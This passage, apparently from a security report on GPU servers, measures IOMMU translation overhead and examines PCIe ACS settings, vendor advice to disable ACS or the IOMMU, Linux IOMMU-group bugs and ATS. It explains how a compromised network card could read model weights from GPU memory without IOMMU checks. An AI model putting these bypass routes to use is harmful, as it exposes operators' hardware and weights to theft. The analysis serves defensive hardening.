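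If customers must share an IOMMU, the provider can look for the attack in the IOMMU's performance counters, which Intel has offered since its third generation of Xeon Scalable processors. Kim and colleagues built a detector that recognized their attack with about 98% accuracy and increased CPU use by 5%. Dividing the IOTLB between customers would remove the leak, but each device would have fewer cached translations and slower DMA. Kim and colleagues found an Intel patent for such a scheme but found no product that used it.

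## What IOMMU translation costs at high data rates

Administrators select passthrough mode or turn the IOMMU off mainly because they expect translation to slow the server down. It can, because the IOMMU has to walk the page table when a translation is missing from the IOTLB, the kernel has to clear old translations, and the CPU has to create and remove mappings. Published measurements of the loss range from none to more than half of a network card's throughput, depending mostly on the page size and how often the driver replaces its buffers. GPU workloads tend to keep their buffers for a long time, which reduces the overhead.

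### Where the time goes

A table walk delays the device, while the CPU carries on with other work. With the usual 48-bit addresses, the IOMMU has to read four levels of page table before it can let the request through. Only a limited number of requests can be in progress at once, so a longer wait for each one lowers the rate at which data can flow. *Overcoming the IOTLB wall for multi-100-Gbps Linux-based networking* (2023) models the limit roughly as follows:

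requests per second = N / (T_memory + T_IOMMU)

N is the number of requests that can be in progress at once, T_memory is the time each request takes without an IOMMU, and T_IOMMU is the time translation adds to each request. T_IOMMU is close to zero when the translation is in the IOTLB. When too many translations are missing from the IOTLB, the network slows down even though the CPU has time to spare, so an administrator who checks only CPU use will not find the cause.

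Clearing translations takes CPU time, especially in strict mode, where a core waits for each invalidation. Lazy mode avoids most of the waiting but leaves the stale translations described in the previous section.

Creating and removing mappings takes CPU time too. In *Utilizing the IOMMU Scalably* (2015), Peleg, Morrison and colleagues identified address assignment and IOTLB management as the two software bottlenecks when many cores create and remove mappings at once. One of their remedies was to cache recently freed IOVAs so that cores didn't have to search a shared tree for every new address.

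### A 400 Gb/s stream in numbers

A 400 Gb/s network card moves 50 GB per second. The table shows what this rate requires of a 64-entry IOTLB, assuming the card accesses memory in order and each new page causes one 330-nanosecond miss.

| | 4 KiB pages | 2 MiB pages | 1 GiB pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| New pages per second | 12.2 million | 23,842 | 47 |
| Time between new pages | 82 ns | 42 µs | 21 ms |
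| Memory that 64 translations cover | 256 KiB | 128 MiB | 64 GiB |
| Time the card takes to fill that memory | 5.2 µs | 2.7 ms | 1.4 s |
| Total walk time per second of traffic | 4.0 s | 7.9 ms | 15 µs |

With 4 KiB pages, the IOMMU has to continuously run four page-table walks in parallel to keep up with one card, but with 2 MiB pages it spends less than 1% of the time on them.

Researchers estimated the figures of 64 entries and 330 nanoseconds from experiments on Intel processors in 2018 and 2019, because Intel does not document them. Newer hardware can do better. The IOTLB in Kim and colleagues' Xeon covers 1 MiB, but the card would fill even that in 21 microseconds.

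A delay of a third of a microsecond can limit throughput. If the PCIe link allows 32 KiB of writes to be in progress and each takes 400 nanoseconds, the limit is 82 GB/s, above the 50 GB/s that the card needs. If every write also waits 330 nanoseconds for a table walk, the limit falls to 45 GB/s, or 359 Gb/s, and the card has to drop packets.

Strict mode would take far more CPU time if the driver mapped and unmapped each 4 KiB page separately. At the speeds Rajapaksha and colleagues measured for single invalidations, invalidating 12.2 million pages a second would keep about 13 Intel cores or 30 AMD cores waiting constantly. Adding cores might not solve the problem, because they also have to wait for each other to use the IOMMU. Even without invalidations, a single 3 GHz core would have only 246 cycles per page to assign an address, write the table entry and process the data. Drivers can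 reduce this work by mapping larger buffers or keeping the same ones mapped.

### Small packets on older hardware

The first detailed measurements of IOTLB misses concern small transfers on hardware that is now several generations old. Neugebauer and colleagues published them in 2018 with pcie-bench, a tool for measuring PCIe performance. They had deliberately turned off large pages. *User Space Network Drivers* (Emmerich, Huber and colleagues, 2019) reports that on four generations of Intel processors, translation reduced the throughput of 64-byte reads by up to 70% and of 64-byte writes by up to 55% when the transfers ranged over a large area of memory. Transfers of 512 bytes or more lost no throughput.

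Emmerich and colleagues then tested a working network driver instead of a synthetic benchmark. Their driver, ixy, runs as an ordinary program and forwards packets between two 10 Gb/s ports. They ran it on a single core of a Xeon E5-2620 v3 server with an Intel 82599ES network card, forwarding packets in batches of 32.

| Size of transfer or packet | pcie-bench reads, 4 KiB pages | ixy forwarding, 4 KiB pages | ixy forwarding, 2 MiB pages |
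|---|---|---|---|
| 64 bytes | Up to 70% lost | 62% lost | No loss |
| 128 bytes | Not reported | 33% lost | No loss |
| 256 bytes | 30% lost | No loss | No loss |
| 512 bytes or more | No loss | Not reported | Not reported |

The buffer layout explains why the loss was so large for small packets. Each packet gets a 2 KiB buffer however short it is, so two 64-byte packets fill a 4 KiB page, and one table walk serves only 128 bytes of data instead of 4,096. Since ixy allocates its buffers once and reuses them, the loss came from table walks, not mapping or invalidation. Large pages removed the loss because a few 2 MiB translations covered all the buffers.

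Emmerich and colleagues also lost a file system to stray DMA writes on a misconfigured server without an IOMMU. No attacker was involved, so translation is useful against faulty drivers as well as attacks.

The 62% figure is of little use for estimating the loss on a GPU server, because model weights travel in large blocks, and even a normal 1,500-byte packet is well above the size at which the loss disappeared in this experiment. At higher speeds, however, the limit also affected large packets.

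### The wall above 100 Gb/s

*Overcoming the IOTLB wall* repeated the comparison at 200 Gb/s with the ordinary Linux network stack. The receiving machine had an Intel Xeon Gold 6346 and an NVIDIA ConnectX-6 network card, and ran Linux 5.15. The workload was iPerf, a network benchmark, with 384 TCP connections. The IOMMU was either off or in lazy mode, so the results do not include the full overhead of strict mode.

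With 1,500-byte packets and the IOMMU off, the machine received about 185 Gb/s, close to the theoretical maximum of 188 Gb/s. With the IOMMU on, it reached about 150 Gb/s, a loss of 19%, although CPU use never rose above 60%. Across all packet sizes tested, the loss was at most 20%.

The IOMMU did not reduce throughput until about 130 Gb/s. Above that, the card began to drop packets, and each drop made the next one more likely. TCP holds later packets in memory until the missing one arrives, so the kernel gets its buffers back late and in a different order. The buffers the card uses in sequence then no longer lie on the same page, which causes more IOTLB misses and more drops. When the researchers deliberately dropped about 3% of packets, misses per MiB rose by up to two and a half times.

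This began at a higher data rate when packets were larger. With 1,500-byte packets, there were about 420 misses per MiB and it began at around 130 Gb/s. With 3,690-byte packets, there were about 360 misses per MiB and it began at around 150 Gb/s. Multiplying misses per MiB by the data rate gives about 6.5 million misses per second in both cases, which suggests that this processor could handle a fixed number of misses per second regardless of packet size. A 400 Gb/s stream on 4 KiB pages would cause at least 12.2 million misses per second, nearly twice as many.

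Other processors had different limits. At 100 Gb/s, the IOMMU did not reduce throughput on the Xeon Gold 6346, but it did on two older Xeon generations, Skylake and Cascade Lake. Operators therefore cannot assume that the 130 Gb/s threshold applies to other servers.

The researchers then changed how Linux allocates receive buffers, so that many buffers shared one 2 MiB mapping. This cut misses by up to a factor of ten. The loss fell to 5% with 1,500-byte packets and almost disappeared with larger ones.

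With large pages, the network driver often failed to reuse its buffers and could use up 1 GiB of prepared memory per queue in about 100 seconds at full speed. When the researchers forced it to reuse a fixed set of 512 large pages per queue, the buffers gradually fell out of order, and misses began to rise after about two minutes. The prototype also covered only incoming data. Placing a program's outgoing data in large pages does not solve this, because Linux network drivers usually still create 4 KiB IOMMU mappings for it.

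Larger mappings also weaken security. One 2 MiB entry gives the card access to 512 times as much memory as a 4 KiB entry, and the card keeps that access for longer. The researchers argue that this is acceptable if the kernel uses the mapped memory only for device buffers. Otherwise the card could read whatever the kernel later stored there, as in the page-sharing attacks on Linux described earlier.

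*Fast & Safe IO Memory Protection* (Rubin, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes a design that reduces the time each IOTLB miss takes, rather than only trying to prevent misses. They report that this almost eliminates the overhead while keeping the strongest form of protection. The design needs small changes to the operating system and none to the hardware. If it works as well on other servers, operators would no longer have to choose between the speed of lazy mode and the safety of strict mode. The paper also cites studies of production data centres in which IOMMU overheads greatly reduced throughput and made the slowest requests take orders of magnitude longer.

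### Measurements from GPU and RDMA systems

*ATS vs IOMMU-regroup* (Linux Plumbers Conference, 2024) describes virtual machines on servers with eight H100 GPUs and eight 400 Gb/s network cards, where direct GPU-to-card traffic reached only about 85 Gb/s. The slowdown came from the route the traffic took through the PCIe tree rather than from IOMMU translation, as the next two sections explain.

Two large cloud operators published their experience in 2025. *Vela* (Mohan, Walkup and colleagues, 2025) describes IBM's cluster of NVIDIA A100 GPUs, on which customers train models inside virtual machines. IBM keeps the IOMMU on and uses large pages for the virtual machines' memory. When training a 50-billion-parameter model on about 1,500 GPUs, the cluster reached roughly 80% of the ideal throughput. Mohan and colleagues do not compare this with a run in which the IOMMU was off, and communication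 between so many GPUs takes time on any cluster, so the 20% shortfall does not measure how much the IOMMU slows training. The result does show that large-scale training is practical with the IOMMU on.

Lu, Gao and colleagues (2025) report in *Alibaba Stellar* that on one server model they could not combine passthrough mode with ATS, which they needed for fast GPU traffic in containers. They therefore turned translation on for the host's own devices, and a customer then complained about slow TCP connections. They traced the slowdown to the kernel's TCP traffic, which now had to go through the IOMMU, but do not say how much throughput it lost. The complaint fits the other measurements because TCP, unlike RDMA, constantly replaces its buffers.

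Alibaba's containers run in small virtual machines, and the host had to pin all of a container's memory before any RDMA could start. Alibaba measured 390 seconds to pin 1.6 TB, or about a microsecond for every 4 KiB. Its new system pins memory only when a program needs it for DMA, which makes containers start 15 times faster. On-demand pinning may also help security, since a device that has mappings only for the memory in use can reach less of the container's memory.

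Other recent work also suggests that IOMMU translation can slow devices, but it is less representative of a real GPU server. Kumar, Li and Etsion (2025) argue in *Rethinking IOMMU for Future IO Devices* that fast devices can easily use more memory than the IOTLB covers, and that the resulting table walks keep them from reaching their full bandwidth. On an embedded Arm board, Costa and colleagues found that small transfers took up to 1.79 times as long when another device was using the same IOMMU, whose first-level cache held 64 translations. Larger transfers were much less affected.

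*Mitigating the Bandwidth Wall via Data-Streaming System-Accelerator Co-Design*, a simulation study published in 2026, estimated that translation took between 1.0% and 6.5% of the running time on an AI accelerator that multiplies matrices. The highest figure came from the largest test, in which matrices of 2,048 by 2,048 numbers filled 12,288 pages. At 4 KiB per page, that is 48 MiB, far less than a large language model needs, and the paper suggests larger pages for bigger workloads. However, a typical GPU keeps the model's weights in its own memory during a calculation, so its matrix operations do not depend on the host's IOMMU in this way.

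### Why GPU workloads avoid most of the cost

A GPU server does much of its DMA through pinned buffers and memory registered for RDMA, which generally stay mapped while a job uses them. For these buffers, mapping and invalidation add time when the job starts and stops, but strict mode is no slower than lazy mode while the job runs.

Large pages can make table walks rare, though they don't eliminate them. In the worked example, changing from 4 KiB to 2 MiB pages reduced the walks from 12.2 million a second to fewer than 24,000. The buffer has to occupy physically contiguous memory, and the driver has to create large IOMMU mappings for it. On a server that has been running for a long time, free memory may be too fragmented for this, so it helps to reserve large pages at boot.

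Loading a model involves more short-lived buffers, but it doesn't happen often. At the speeds measured in the 200 Gb/s experiment, 140 GB of weights would arrive in 6.1 seconds with the IOMMU off and 7.5 seconds with it on. An operator who loads a model once a day would hardly notice the extra 1.4 seconds, but one who starts new copies all day as demand changes might.

After loading, the GPU reads the weights from its own memory without involving the host's IOMMU. The page size of the pinned buffer matters throughout the run only if the serving software keeps part of the model in host memory.

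The network may not be busy enough for the IOMMU to become the bottleneck. *Full-Pipeline Inference Optimization for MiMo-V2.5 Series* (2026) describes eight 400 Gb/s network cards as standard for current GPU machines. With 4 KiB pages, together they could require 98 million translations a second, divided among the server's IOMMUs. But the MiMo developers write that current inference software struggles to fill these links, and that some in the industry therefore want slower cards to save money. In their own tests, with transfers of 1 MB each, a single process read 170 GB/s by RDMA with a latency of 280 microseconds. A 330-nanosecond table walk would add about 0.1% to that latency. They do not report whether the IOMMU was on.

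Large pages and long-lived mappings should therefore remove most of the translation overhead for traffic between devices and host memory in GPU training and serving. This conclusion combines measurements of ordinary networking with what is known about how GPU software uses memory. None of these studies ran the same training or serving job with the IOMMU on and off. An operator can make that comparison in an afternoon on one server, using the IOMMU's performance counters to count misses per MiB of data.

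### Conflicting advice to operators

Advice to administrators depends on whether they run virtual machines, and for servers without them it often favours speed, as in the AMD tuning manuals that Li cited. *Overcoming the IOTLB wall* notes that high-performance systems tend to disable the IOMMU altogether. Researchers have reinforced this habit by often turning off security features in network performance studies to get the best results. The fastest published figures may therefore come from machines without protection.

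Guides for virtualized GPU servers recommend the opposite, because a hypervisor cannot safely give a device to a virtual machine without translation. IBM's instructions for Vela first enable VT-d, ACS and related features in the server's firmware, then set up large pages in both the hypervisor and the virtual machine's configuration. VMware's *Deploy Distributed LLM Inference with GPUDirect RDMA over InfiniBand*, a guide for servers with eight NVIDIA GPUs, includes recommended firmware settings, a check of the ACS configuration and a step that enables ATS, which needs an IOMMU to supply the translations, on every ConnectX-7 network card.

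These guides can still leave the host exposed, because GPUs also work well in virtual machines when the host is in passthrough mode. An administrator who follows one should separately check how the host handles devices it doesn't assign to virtual machines.

The cost of translation depends on the card, the page size and how often buffers are remapped, but much of the advice in favour of passthrough also treats it as a single number. A manual written for a 10 or 40 Gb/s card with 4 KiB pages and constant remapping describes a real slowdown, but conditions are quite different on a GPU server with pinned buffers and large pages. If ordinary TCP or storage traffic slows down, lazy mode is a better first remedy than passthrough because it keeps most of the protection.

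### How many servers have the IOMMU on

Papers disagree about how often the IOMMU is enabled in practice. DMAAUTH (Wang et al.) says that most systems leave it off because of the performance loss. GPUBreach, a 2026 paper on an attack in which a GPU takes over its host, says that most production systems keep it on. Each claim suits its paper's argument, since DMAAUTH proposes an alternative to the IOMMU and GPUBreach describes an attack that works despite it.

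Evidence on whether systems use the IOMMU by default is mixed. In the Thunderclap tests, published in 2019, only macOS did, which supports Wang and colleagues. Li wrote in 2026 that the IOMMU is on in AMD machines and often off in Intel machines, which suggests that a server's default may now depend on its processor brand.

Linux can use the IOMMU only if the firmware also makes it available, so two servers with the same Linux installation can differ in whether they use it. IBM's instructions list VT-d among the firmware features to enable, which suggests that IBM did not want to rely on the manufacturer's default, although it does not show what the default was.

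Both claims could be correct for different groups of machines. Cloud providers that assign GPUs to virtual machines have to keep the IOMMU on, and they operate a large share of production GPU servers. Companies and laboratories that run their own software directly on the hardware don't have to, and they have a performance reason to turn it off. The two groups of researchers may also mean different things by "on", since a host in passthrough mode would support the claim in GPUBreach even though the IOMMU doesn't confine the host's own devices.

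The share of GPU servers that translate DMA from their own network cards and drives would be the more useful number for assessing the safety of model weights. Even a provider as large as Alibaba may have used passthrough mode on its hosts until a problem with GPU traffic forced a change. Wang and colleagues are probably closer to the truth on this narrower question, at least for Intel servers without virtual machines, but the evidence comes from only a few systems, one developer's account and the experience of two cloud companies.

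## Direct GPU-to-network-card traffic and PCIe Access Control Services

The IOMMU checks only traffic that reaches the root complex. GPUDirect RDMA is fastest when a PCIe switch below the root complex forwards packets directly between the network card and the GPU. The Access Control Services (ACS) settings determine whether the switch does this or sends the packets up to the root complex. Vendors have long told operators of servers without virtual machines to turn ACS off. With ACS off, a compromised network card can reach GPU memory regardless of what the IOMMU's tables allow.

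### One transfer from a network card to a GPU

Suppose a training job sends data from one server to a GPU in another, and the receiving network card is under the same PCIe switch as the GPU. The program on the receiving server reserves a buffer in GPU memory. NVIDIA's driver pins the buffer in place, makes it accessible through the GPU's BAR and gives the network card's driver a list of addresses. The card's driver then programs the card's DMA engine with the list, as NVIDIA's *Developing a Linux Kernel Module using GPUDirect RDMA* explains. A communication library starts the transfer and later unpins the memory.

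When the data arrives, the card sends memory write requests to those addresses. According to an older NVIDIA manual, *Developing a Linux Kernel module using RDMA for GPUDirect*, a device writes to another device's BAR the same way it writes to system memory. The route therefore depends on the switch.

With ACS redirection off, the switch sends the packet straight down to the GPU, so the IOMMU cannot check it.

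With redirection on, the switch sends the packet up to the root complex even though the GPU is attached to the same switch. In lazy or strict mode, the IOMMU then checks the packet as it would any other. If the network card has a mapping to the GPU's BAR, the root complex sends the packet back down through the switch to the GPU.

Redirected traffic crosses the link between the switch and the CPU twice, and several GPUs and cards may share that link. This detour is why the H100 virtual machines in the Linux Plumbers Conference slides reached only about 85 Gb/s. On a host in passthrough mode, redirection adds little security and does not protect the GPU's memory, because the IOMMU lets the card use any address.

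### What each ACS bit does to the packet

ACS has seven control bits. Every switch port and root port that supports ACS has its own set, so the port above the network card can have different settings from the port above the GPU.

| Bit | Name | Effect on traffic between the card and the GPU |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Source Validation | The port above the card blocks a request if the bus number in its requester ID does not belong below that port |
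| 1 | Translation Blocking | The port above the card blocks a request marked as already translated |
| 2 | P2P Request Redirect | The port above the card sends its request up to the root complex instead of across to the GPU |
| 3 | P2P Completion Redirect | The port above the GPU sends the GPU's reply to a read up to the root complex instead of straight back to the card |
| 4 | Upstream Forwarding | A port keeps sending a redirected packet upward, even if the packet's target is below that same port |
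| 5 | P2P Egress Control | The port blocks or redirects requests to particular other ports, according to a list |
| 6 | Direct Translated P2P | A request marked as already translated can go straight to the GPU even when bit 2 is on |

Linux treats a device as isolated only if ACS control bits 0, 2, 3 and 4 are all on along its path. Gunthorpe, a kernel developer at NVIDIA, notes that Linux cannot yet turn on bit 5.

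The ACS bits control where a device's packets may go. *Fix incorrect iommu_groups with PCIe ACS*, the introduction to a series of Gunthorpe's kernel patches, states explicitly that the bits do not stop packets from other devices coming in. To protect a GPU, an administrator therefore has to set the bits on the ports above its neighbours, because setting them only on the GPU's own port would leave its memory open to those devices.

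Source Validation also protects host memory. Without it, a malicious card can send requests under a neighbour's requester ID, and the IOMMU will apply the neighbour's mappings to them. The false ID is more useful for writing than for reading, because the reply to a read would go to the neighbour.

### Reading a neighbour's memory around the IOMMU

With redirection off, a network card with malicious firmware can send read requests to any address in a neighbouring GPU's BAR. The switch delivers them, the GPU replies, and the card can send the data out over the network. Neither strict mode nor an empty page table for the card prevents this. The IOMMU reports no faults, so the kernel log contains no warning. The card does not have to search for the BAR, because its driver gives it addresses inside the BAR for every legitimate transfer.

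The size of the BAR limits how much GPU memory a neighbouring device can reach at one time. BAR sizes are powers of two, so a GPU with 80 GB of memory needs a 128 GiB BAR to expose all of it at once. A 256 MiB BAR could expose only about 0.3% of that memory at a time. An operator can check each device's BAR size in Linux.

The GPU's driver decides which parts of its memory appear in the BAR, so the BAR's size alone does not show what a neighbouring device can read. NVIDIA's *GPUDirect RDMA Peer Memory Client* describes a kernel module, nvidia-peermem, that gives network cards direct read and write access to the GPU's video memory. It is uncertain how much of that memory the driver exposes by default on current data-centre GPUs. An operator should assume that the exposed memory can include the model's weights unless a test on the actual server shows otherwise. A 400 Gb/s network card could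 copy 80 GB in 1.6 seconds.

The manuals and kernel patches that describe this route do not demonstrate an attack through it. Normal operation provides partial evidence that an attack is possible, because a network card reaches GPU memory without an IOMMU check whenever a PCIe switch forwards a GPUDirect transfer directly to the GPU. A malicious transfer would differ only in its address. It remains unproven how far beyond the registered buffers a card could read on a particular GPU.

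Some NVMe drives can also be targets because they have their own memory that other devices can use, and one GPU can address another through the same switch.

### IOMMU groups and why virtual machines need ACS

Redirection matters even without an attacker or a software error when a virtual machine controls a device directly, because the IOMMU has to translate the guest's addresses. *iommu groups inside and out* (2014) gives the example of a guest's network card writing to an address in the guest's memory that happens to match the BAR of a disk controller belonging to the host. If a switch routes the write before the address is translated, the data goes to the disk controller instead of the guest's memory.

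Linux tries to prevent this by sorting devices into IOMMU groups. A group is the smallest set of devices that the IOMMU can isolate from all others. Two devices belong in the same group if the IOMMU cannot distinguish their requests, which is common with older PCI devices behind a bridge, or if one can send the other packets that bypass the IOMMU. If any switch or port on the way to the root complex lacks ACS, Linux groups the devices below it together.

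VFIO, the Linux framework for assigning devices to virtual machines, works with whole groups. In the blog post's example, a wireless adapter shares a group with a flash card reader, so an administrator assigning the adapter to a guest must also take the card reader away from the host. The guest doesn't have to receive the card reader, but nobody else can use it while the guest has the adapter. Sagar (2025), in *PCI: Extend ACS configurability*, states a stricter rule, that all devices in a group must go to the same virtual machine.

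If a cloud provider turns redirection off to speed up GPUDirect, a network card and several GPUs under one switch fall into the same IOMMU group, and the provider can no longer rent them to different customers. Leaving redirection on keeps the groups small, but the traffic takes the detour. Address Translation Services, which the next section covers, can provide both small groups and direct traffic.

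Some administrators use an unofficial kernel patch that makes Linux report devices as isolated when the hardware has not confirmed it. The patch splits the IOMMU groups but changes nothing in the switch. According to the blog post, misdirected packets may be so rare that nobody connects them with the patch. The Linux Plumbers Conference slides list the patch as one way to regroup devices. On a server shared by several customers, using it could lead to two customers being assigned devices that can read each other's memory.

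### Advice to turn ACS off

NVIDIA's *GPU troubleshooting* recommends turning ACS off unless the server runs virtual machines, which need it. The page is part of the guide for NCCL, the library that most multi-GPU training software on NVIDIA hardware uses for communication. It warns that VT-d or another IOMMU can redirect all direct traffic to the root complex, causing a large loss of performance or a hang. According to the guide, an administrator can solve the problem on some systems by turning VT-d off in the firmware settings. For Broadcom PLX switches, the administrator can turn ACS off from Linux but has to do so again after every restart.

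Other vendors give similar advice. Huawei's *Low Cross-Ring PIX Bandwidth Due to ACS Triggered by IOMMU* describes servers whose Ascend AI processors exchange data through a PCIe switch. Bandwidth between the processors was lower than expected, and sending in both directions at once was no faster than sending in one. That pattern fits the detour, since both streams would have to go up and back down the same link and share its capacity.

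Huawei found that turning ACS off might not be enough, because the Linux kernel turns it on whenever the Intel IOMMU is enabled. Its solution is to disable the IOMMU in Linux and, if necessary, in the firmware. The first step is to remove the settings that had the IOMMU on in passthrough mode. For a host in that mode, disabling the IOMMU does not expose any more host memory to the host's own devices, but it removes interrupt remapping and makes it unsafe to assign devices to virtual machines.

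Supermicro gave the same advice a decade ago for NVIDIA's K80, a card with two GPU chips and a PLX switch. Firmware released after February 2015 turned ACS off in that switch, but the company warned that the operating system could turn it back on. When a customer's GPU-to-GPU test failed on a different motherboard, Supermicro (2021) recommended disabling the IOMMU under Linux but enabling it under Windows Server 2019. Supermicro does not explain the difference.

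These pages show what vendors recommend, not how many operators follow them. They also combine measures with very different effects on security:

| Measure | Direct GPU traffic | What the server loses |
|---|---|---|
| Turn off redirection only (bits 2, 3 and 5) | Yes | Checks on traffic between the affected devices |
| Turn off every ACS bit | Yes | The same, plus the check on requester IDs |
| Turn off the IOMMU in firmware | Yes, where this also turns ACS off | The same, plus all IOMMU protection of host memory |

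According to the Linux Plumbers slides, clearing bits 2, 3 and 5 is enough to allow direct traffic. Linux has had an option for this, disable_acs_redir, for years. The script in NVIDIA's guide clears the entire ACS control register of every PCIe device that has one, including ports with no GPU nearby. An operator who runs it also disables Source Validation across the server, which does not increase speed. A network card could then use a neighbouring drive's mappings to overwrite host memory, even in strict mode.

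Disabling the IOMMU to solve a routing problem is the most harmful choice, because a compromised network card can then reach the server's page cache, kernel and credentials. Turning off redirection while keeping the IOMMU in strict mode still protects all three from the card.

### The Grace Blackwell settings

NVIDIA's newer servers need several ACS bits enabled, even without virtual machines. In older GPU servers, separate PCIe switches connected the GPUs and network cards. The ConnectX-8 network card in NVIDIA's HGX B300 and GB300 NVL72 systems has a built-in PCIe switch. In the Grace Blackwell design, each GPU's PCIe link runs through this built-in switch. Slides from the 2025 Hot Chips conference describe ConnectX as the chip that links the GPU to the outside world.

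Direct traffic between a GPU and a network card usually relies on ATS, but the Grace CPU does not support ATS for PCIe devices, according to NVIDIA's *Platform Software and Configuration*. NVIDIA therefore added a second function to the card, called Data Direct, which only performs DMA. As a result, the card appears in two PCIe trees, once for ordinary traffic with the CPU and once beside the GPU.

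A program chooses the Data Direct route when it registers memory with the card. The card then creates a memory key, a record with a start address, a length, and read and write permissions. NVIDIA's *Networking Linux Kernel Patch Support for ConnectX-8 and ConnectX-9* specifies that such a key must use the access mode "PA", which stands for physical address. The card itself enforces the key's address range and permissions, so they can restrict a remote machine or a faulty program but not a card with malicious firmware.

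NVIDIA's guide gives different settings for the ports on either side of the route:

| Port | Source Validation | Request Redirect | Completion Redirect | Upstream Forwarding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch port above Data Direct | On | **Off** | On | On |
| Switch port above the GPU | On | On | **Off** | On |
| Grace root port | **Off** | On | On | On |

When the card sends a request to the GPU, the switch routes it directly there because Request Redirect is off on the port above Data Direct. If the request is a read, the GPU's reply enters the port above the GPU, where Completion Redirect is also off, so the switch sends the reply straight back to the card. Neither packet passes through the IOMMU.

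Requests from the GPU to the network card take a different route, because Request Redirect on the GPU's port sends them up to the root complex. The new layout therefore restores the IOMMU check on these requests, but not on requests from the network card to the GPU. This leaves the main gap open for anyone trying to protect weights in GPU memory from a compromised card.

The layout limits how far such a card can reach. NVIDIA's *rdma_topo* (2025), a tool that calculates and checks these settings, checks that each Data Direct function has exactly one GPU in its tree and reports an error if it finds any other device there. A compromised card can thus reach one GPU directly, instead of every GPU under a shared switch. The card's main function and all remaining ports keep full redirection. Source Validation on both switch ports also makes it hard for the card to impersonate a device on another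 bus. However, an attacker who can alter one card's firmware through a bad update can probably alter every card in the cluster.

When the switch is built into the network card, the same chip runs the card's firmware and enforces the ACS settings. If malicious firmware could change how the switch routes packets, the settings in the table would no longer restrict it. An operator should ask NVIDIA how the chip separates the two functions.

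Source Validation is turned off at the root port, but the switch ports below it already check the same packets. According to the comments in rdma_topo, turning it off makes Linux put the whole tree into one IOMMU group and avoids kernel bugs in the handling of unusual ACS settings. The tool then checks that the GPU and Data Direct are in the same group. The shared group matches the hardware, since the network card can reach the GPU without an IOMMU check.

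On kernels that cannot apply the settings at boot, rdma_topo can change them afterwards, but NVIDIA advises against this. The administrator has to turn off a safety check in the GPU driver, and the tool's documentation warns that an ordinary program could then cause hardware errors that affect the whole machine.

The change can cause problems for operators who reuse an older configuration. In its guide, NVIDIA tells them to remove nvidia-acs-disable, a package on some older systems, because it forces ACS off. NVIDIA first released the guide in July 2025 and issued new ACS settings that August (NVIDIA, 2025), so a server set up from the original version may have different ACS bits enabled.

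The Grace Blackwell settings do not apply to every server with a built-in switch. If the network card and GPU share that switch but the card has no Data Direct function, rdma_topo still turns off all four isolation bits on a host without virtual machines, so some bare-metal servers with the newer hardware still run without redirection. On a virtualized host, it turns on all four bits and also sets Direct Translated P2P on the network card's port.

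### Peer-to-peer memory in current Linux

According to the Linux kernel documentation's *PCI Peer-to-Peer DMA Support*, Linux always lets its own drivers set up a transfer that a switch can route directly between devices, because the PCIe specification defines that route. The specification does not define how a root complex should pass packets from one PCIe tree to another, so the kernel blocks transfers through the root complex unless the hardware is on a list of machines known to handle them correctly.

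A kernel component called p2pdma manages the memory. A device's driver registers all or part of the device's BAR, and another device's driver can then map that memory with the usual DMA functions. In the documentation's example, a network card writes incoming data directly into memory on an NVMe drive.

GPUs more often use DMA-BUF, a general Linux mechanism for sharing buffers between drivers. The GPU's driver wraps part of the GPU's memory in a DMA-BUF and gives the program a handle. The program passes the handle to the network card's driver, which requests that the GPU's driver map the memory for the card. According to NVIDIA's NCCL guide, this works with the open-source version of NVIDIA's GPU driver and makes nvidia-peermem unnecessary.

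DMA-BUF also lets the GPU's driver take the memory back. The GPU's driver notifies the network card's driver, which must stop the transfers and remove its mappings before the GPU's driver can shut down. This prevents a well-behaved card from writing to GPU memory that is no longer part of the transfer. When redirection and translation are on, it can also stop a malicious card, because the IOMMU blocks requests once the mapping is gone. If redirection is off, a malicious card can keep using the old address.

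Since Linux 6.11, administrators have also been able to choose ACS bits for each port at boot with the config_acs option. Sagar, who wrote it at NVIDIA, argued that the older disable_acs_redir option covered only three of the seven bits and that many other combinations were useful. The kernel cannot work out the right settings itself because they depend on the hardware and the workload. *Backport pci=config_acs parameter with fix commit* (Martin, 2025) proposed adding the option to older Ubuntu kernels because GPUDirect RDMA needed it.

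On a bare-metal GPU server, config_acs allows a much narrower exception than the NCCL script. An administrator can turn off redirection only on the ports between a GPU and its network card, keep Source Validation on, and leave redirection on for drives and management devices. A server that uses its network card only for users' requests and doesn't need GPUDirect can keep redirection on everywhere.

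### When Linux gets the groups wrong

An administrator cannot fully rely on IOMMU groups to show which devices are isolated. Gunthorpe found that Linux could report groups that were too small. Suppose a switch has device A under one port and device B under another, and ACS is off on both ports. A and B can exchange packets directly, so they belong in one group. The kernel put them in separate groups because it checked the path above the switch but not the paths between the switch's own ports. It also wrongly separated them if only one of the ports had ACS off.

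VFIO would then allow an administrator to assign A and B to different virtual machines, even though one could read the other's memory. Gunthorpe called this a security bug and in 2025 proposed new rules that put every device below the switch into the same group if one port lacks full isolation. Gunthorpe expected groups on existing systems to grow and warned that some users who had turned ACS off might have to turn it on again. A provider that combines virtual machines with custom ACS settings should check whether its kernel has this change.

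Groups can also differ between kernels on identical hardware. In a comment on the 2014 blog post, a user with two similar Dell R730 servers reported that Red Hat's kernel put the two ports of an Intel network card in separate groups, while Ubuntu's put them in the same group. According to the reply, Red Hat had confirmed with Intel that the ports were isolated and had added an exception to its kernel.

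A 2026 bug made some IOMMU groups too large. A fix for machines that describe their hardware through a device tree had changed when Linux turns on ACS. Developers also applied the fix to older kernels, which then turned on ACS only after forming the groups. One company reported on the kernel mailing list that some of its systems went from about 90 groups to about 60 after an update. Sadhasivam (2026) proposed withdrawing the change from kernels before 6.15, noting that it had broken isolation on AMD machines. Operators can catch such errors by comparing the groups and ACS bits before and after a kernel update.

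## Devices that translate their own addresses (ATS)

Address Translation Services (ATS) lets a PCIe device get physical addresses from the IOMMU, store them and use them later without another check. Cloud providers want ATS because it lets a network card and a GPU in a virtual machine exchange data directly, which turning off ACS redirection does not make possible there. But a malicious device can use ATS to reach all of a host's memory, even when the IOMMU is in strict mode.

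### One write, step by step

Suppose a network card has to write data to a buffer, and its driver has given it an IOVA. With ATS, the write proceeds as follows:

1. The card sends the root complex a translation request that contains the IOVA.
2. The IOMMU looks up the IOVA in the card's page table and replies with the physical address and the permissions. If the page has no mapping, the card gets no address.
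3. The card stores the reply in its own address translation cache, which works like a private IOTLB.
4. The card sends the write with the physical address and marks it as already translated. The mark is a value in a two-bit field of the packet header called Address Type. Ordinary requests have the value 00 and translated ones have 10. The IOMMU lets the write through without consulting the page table.
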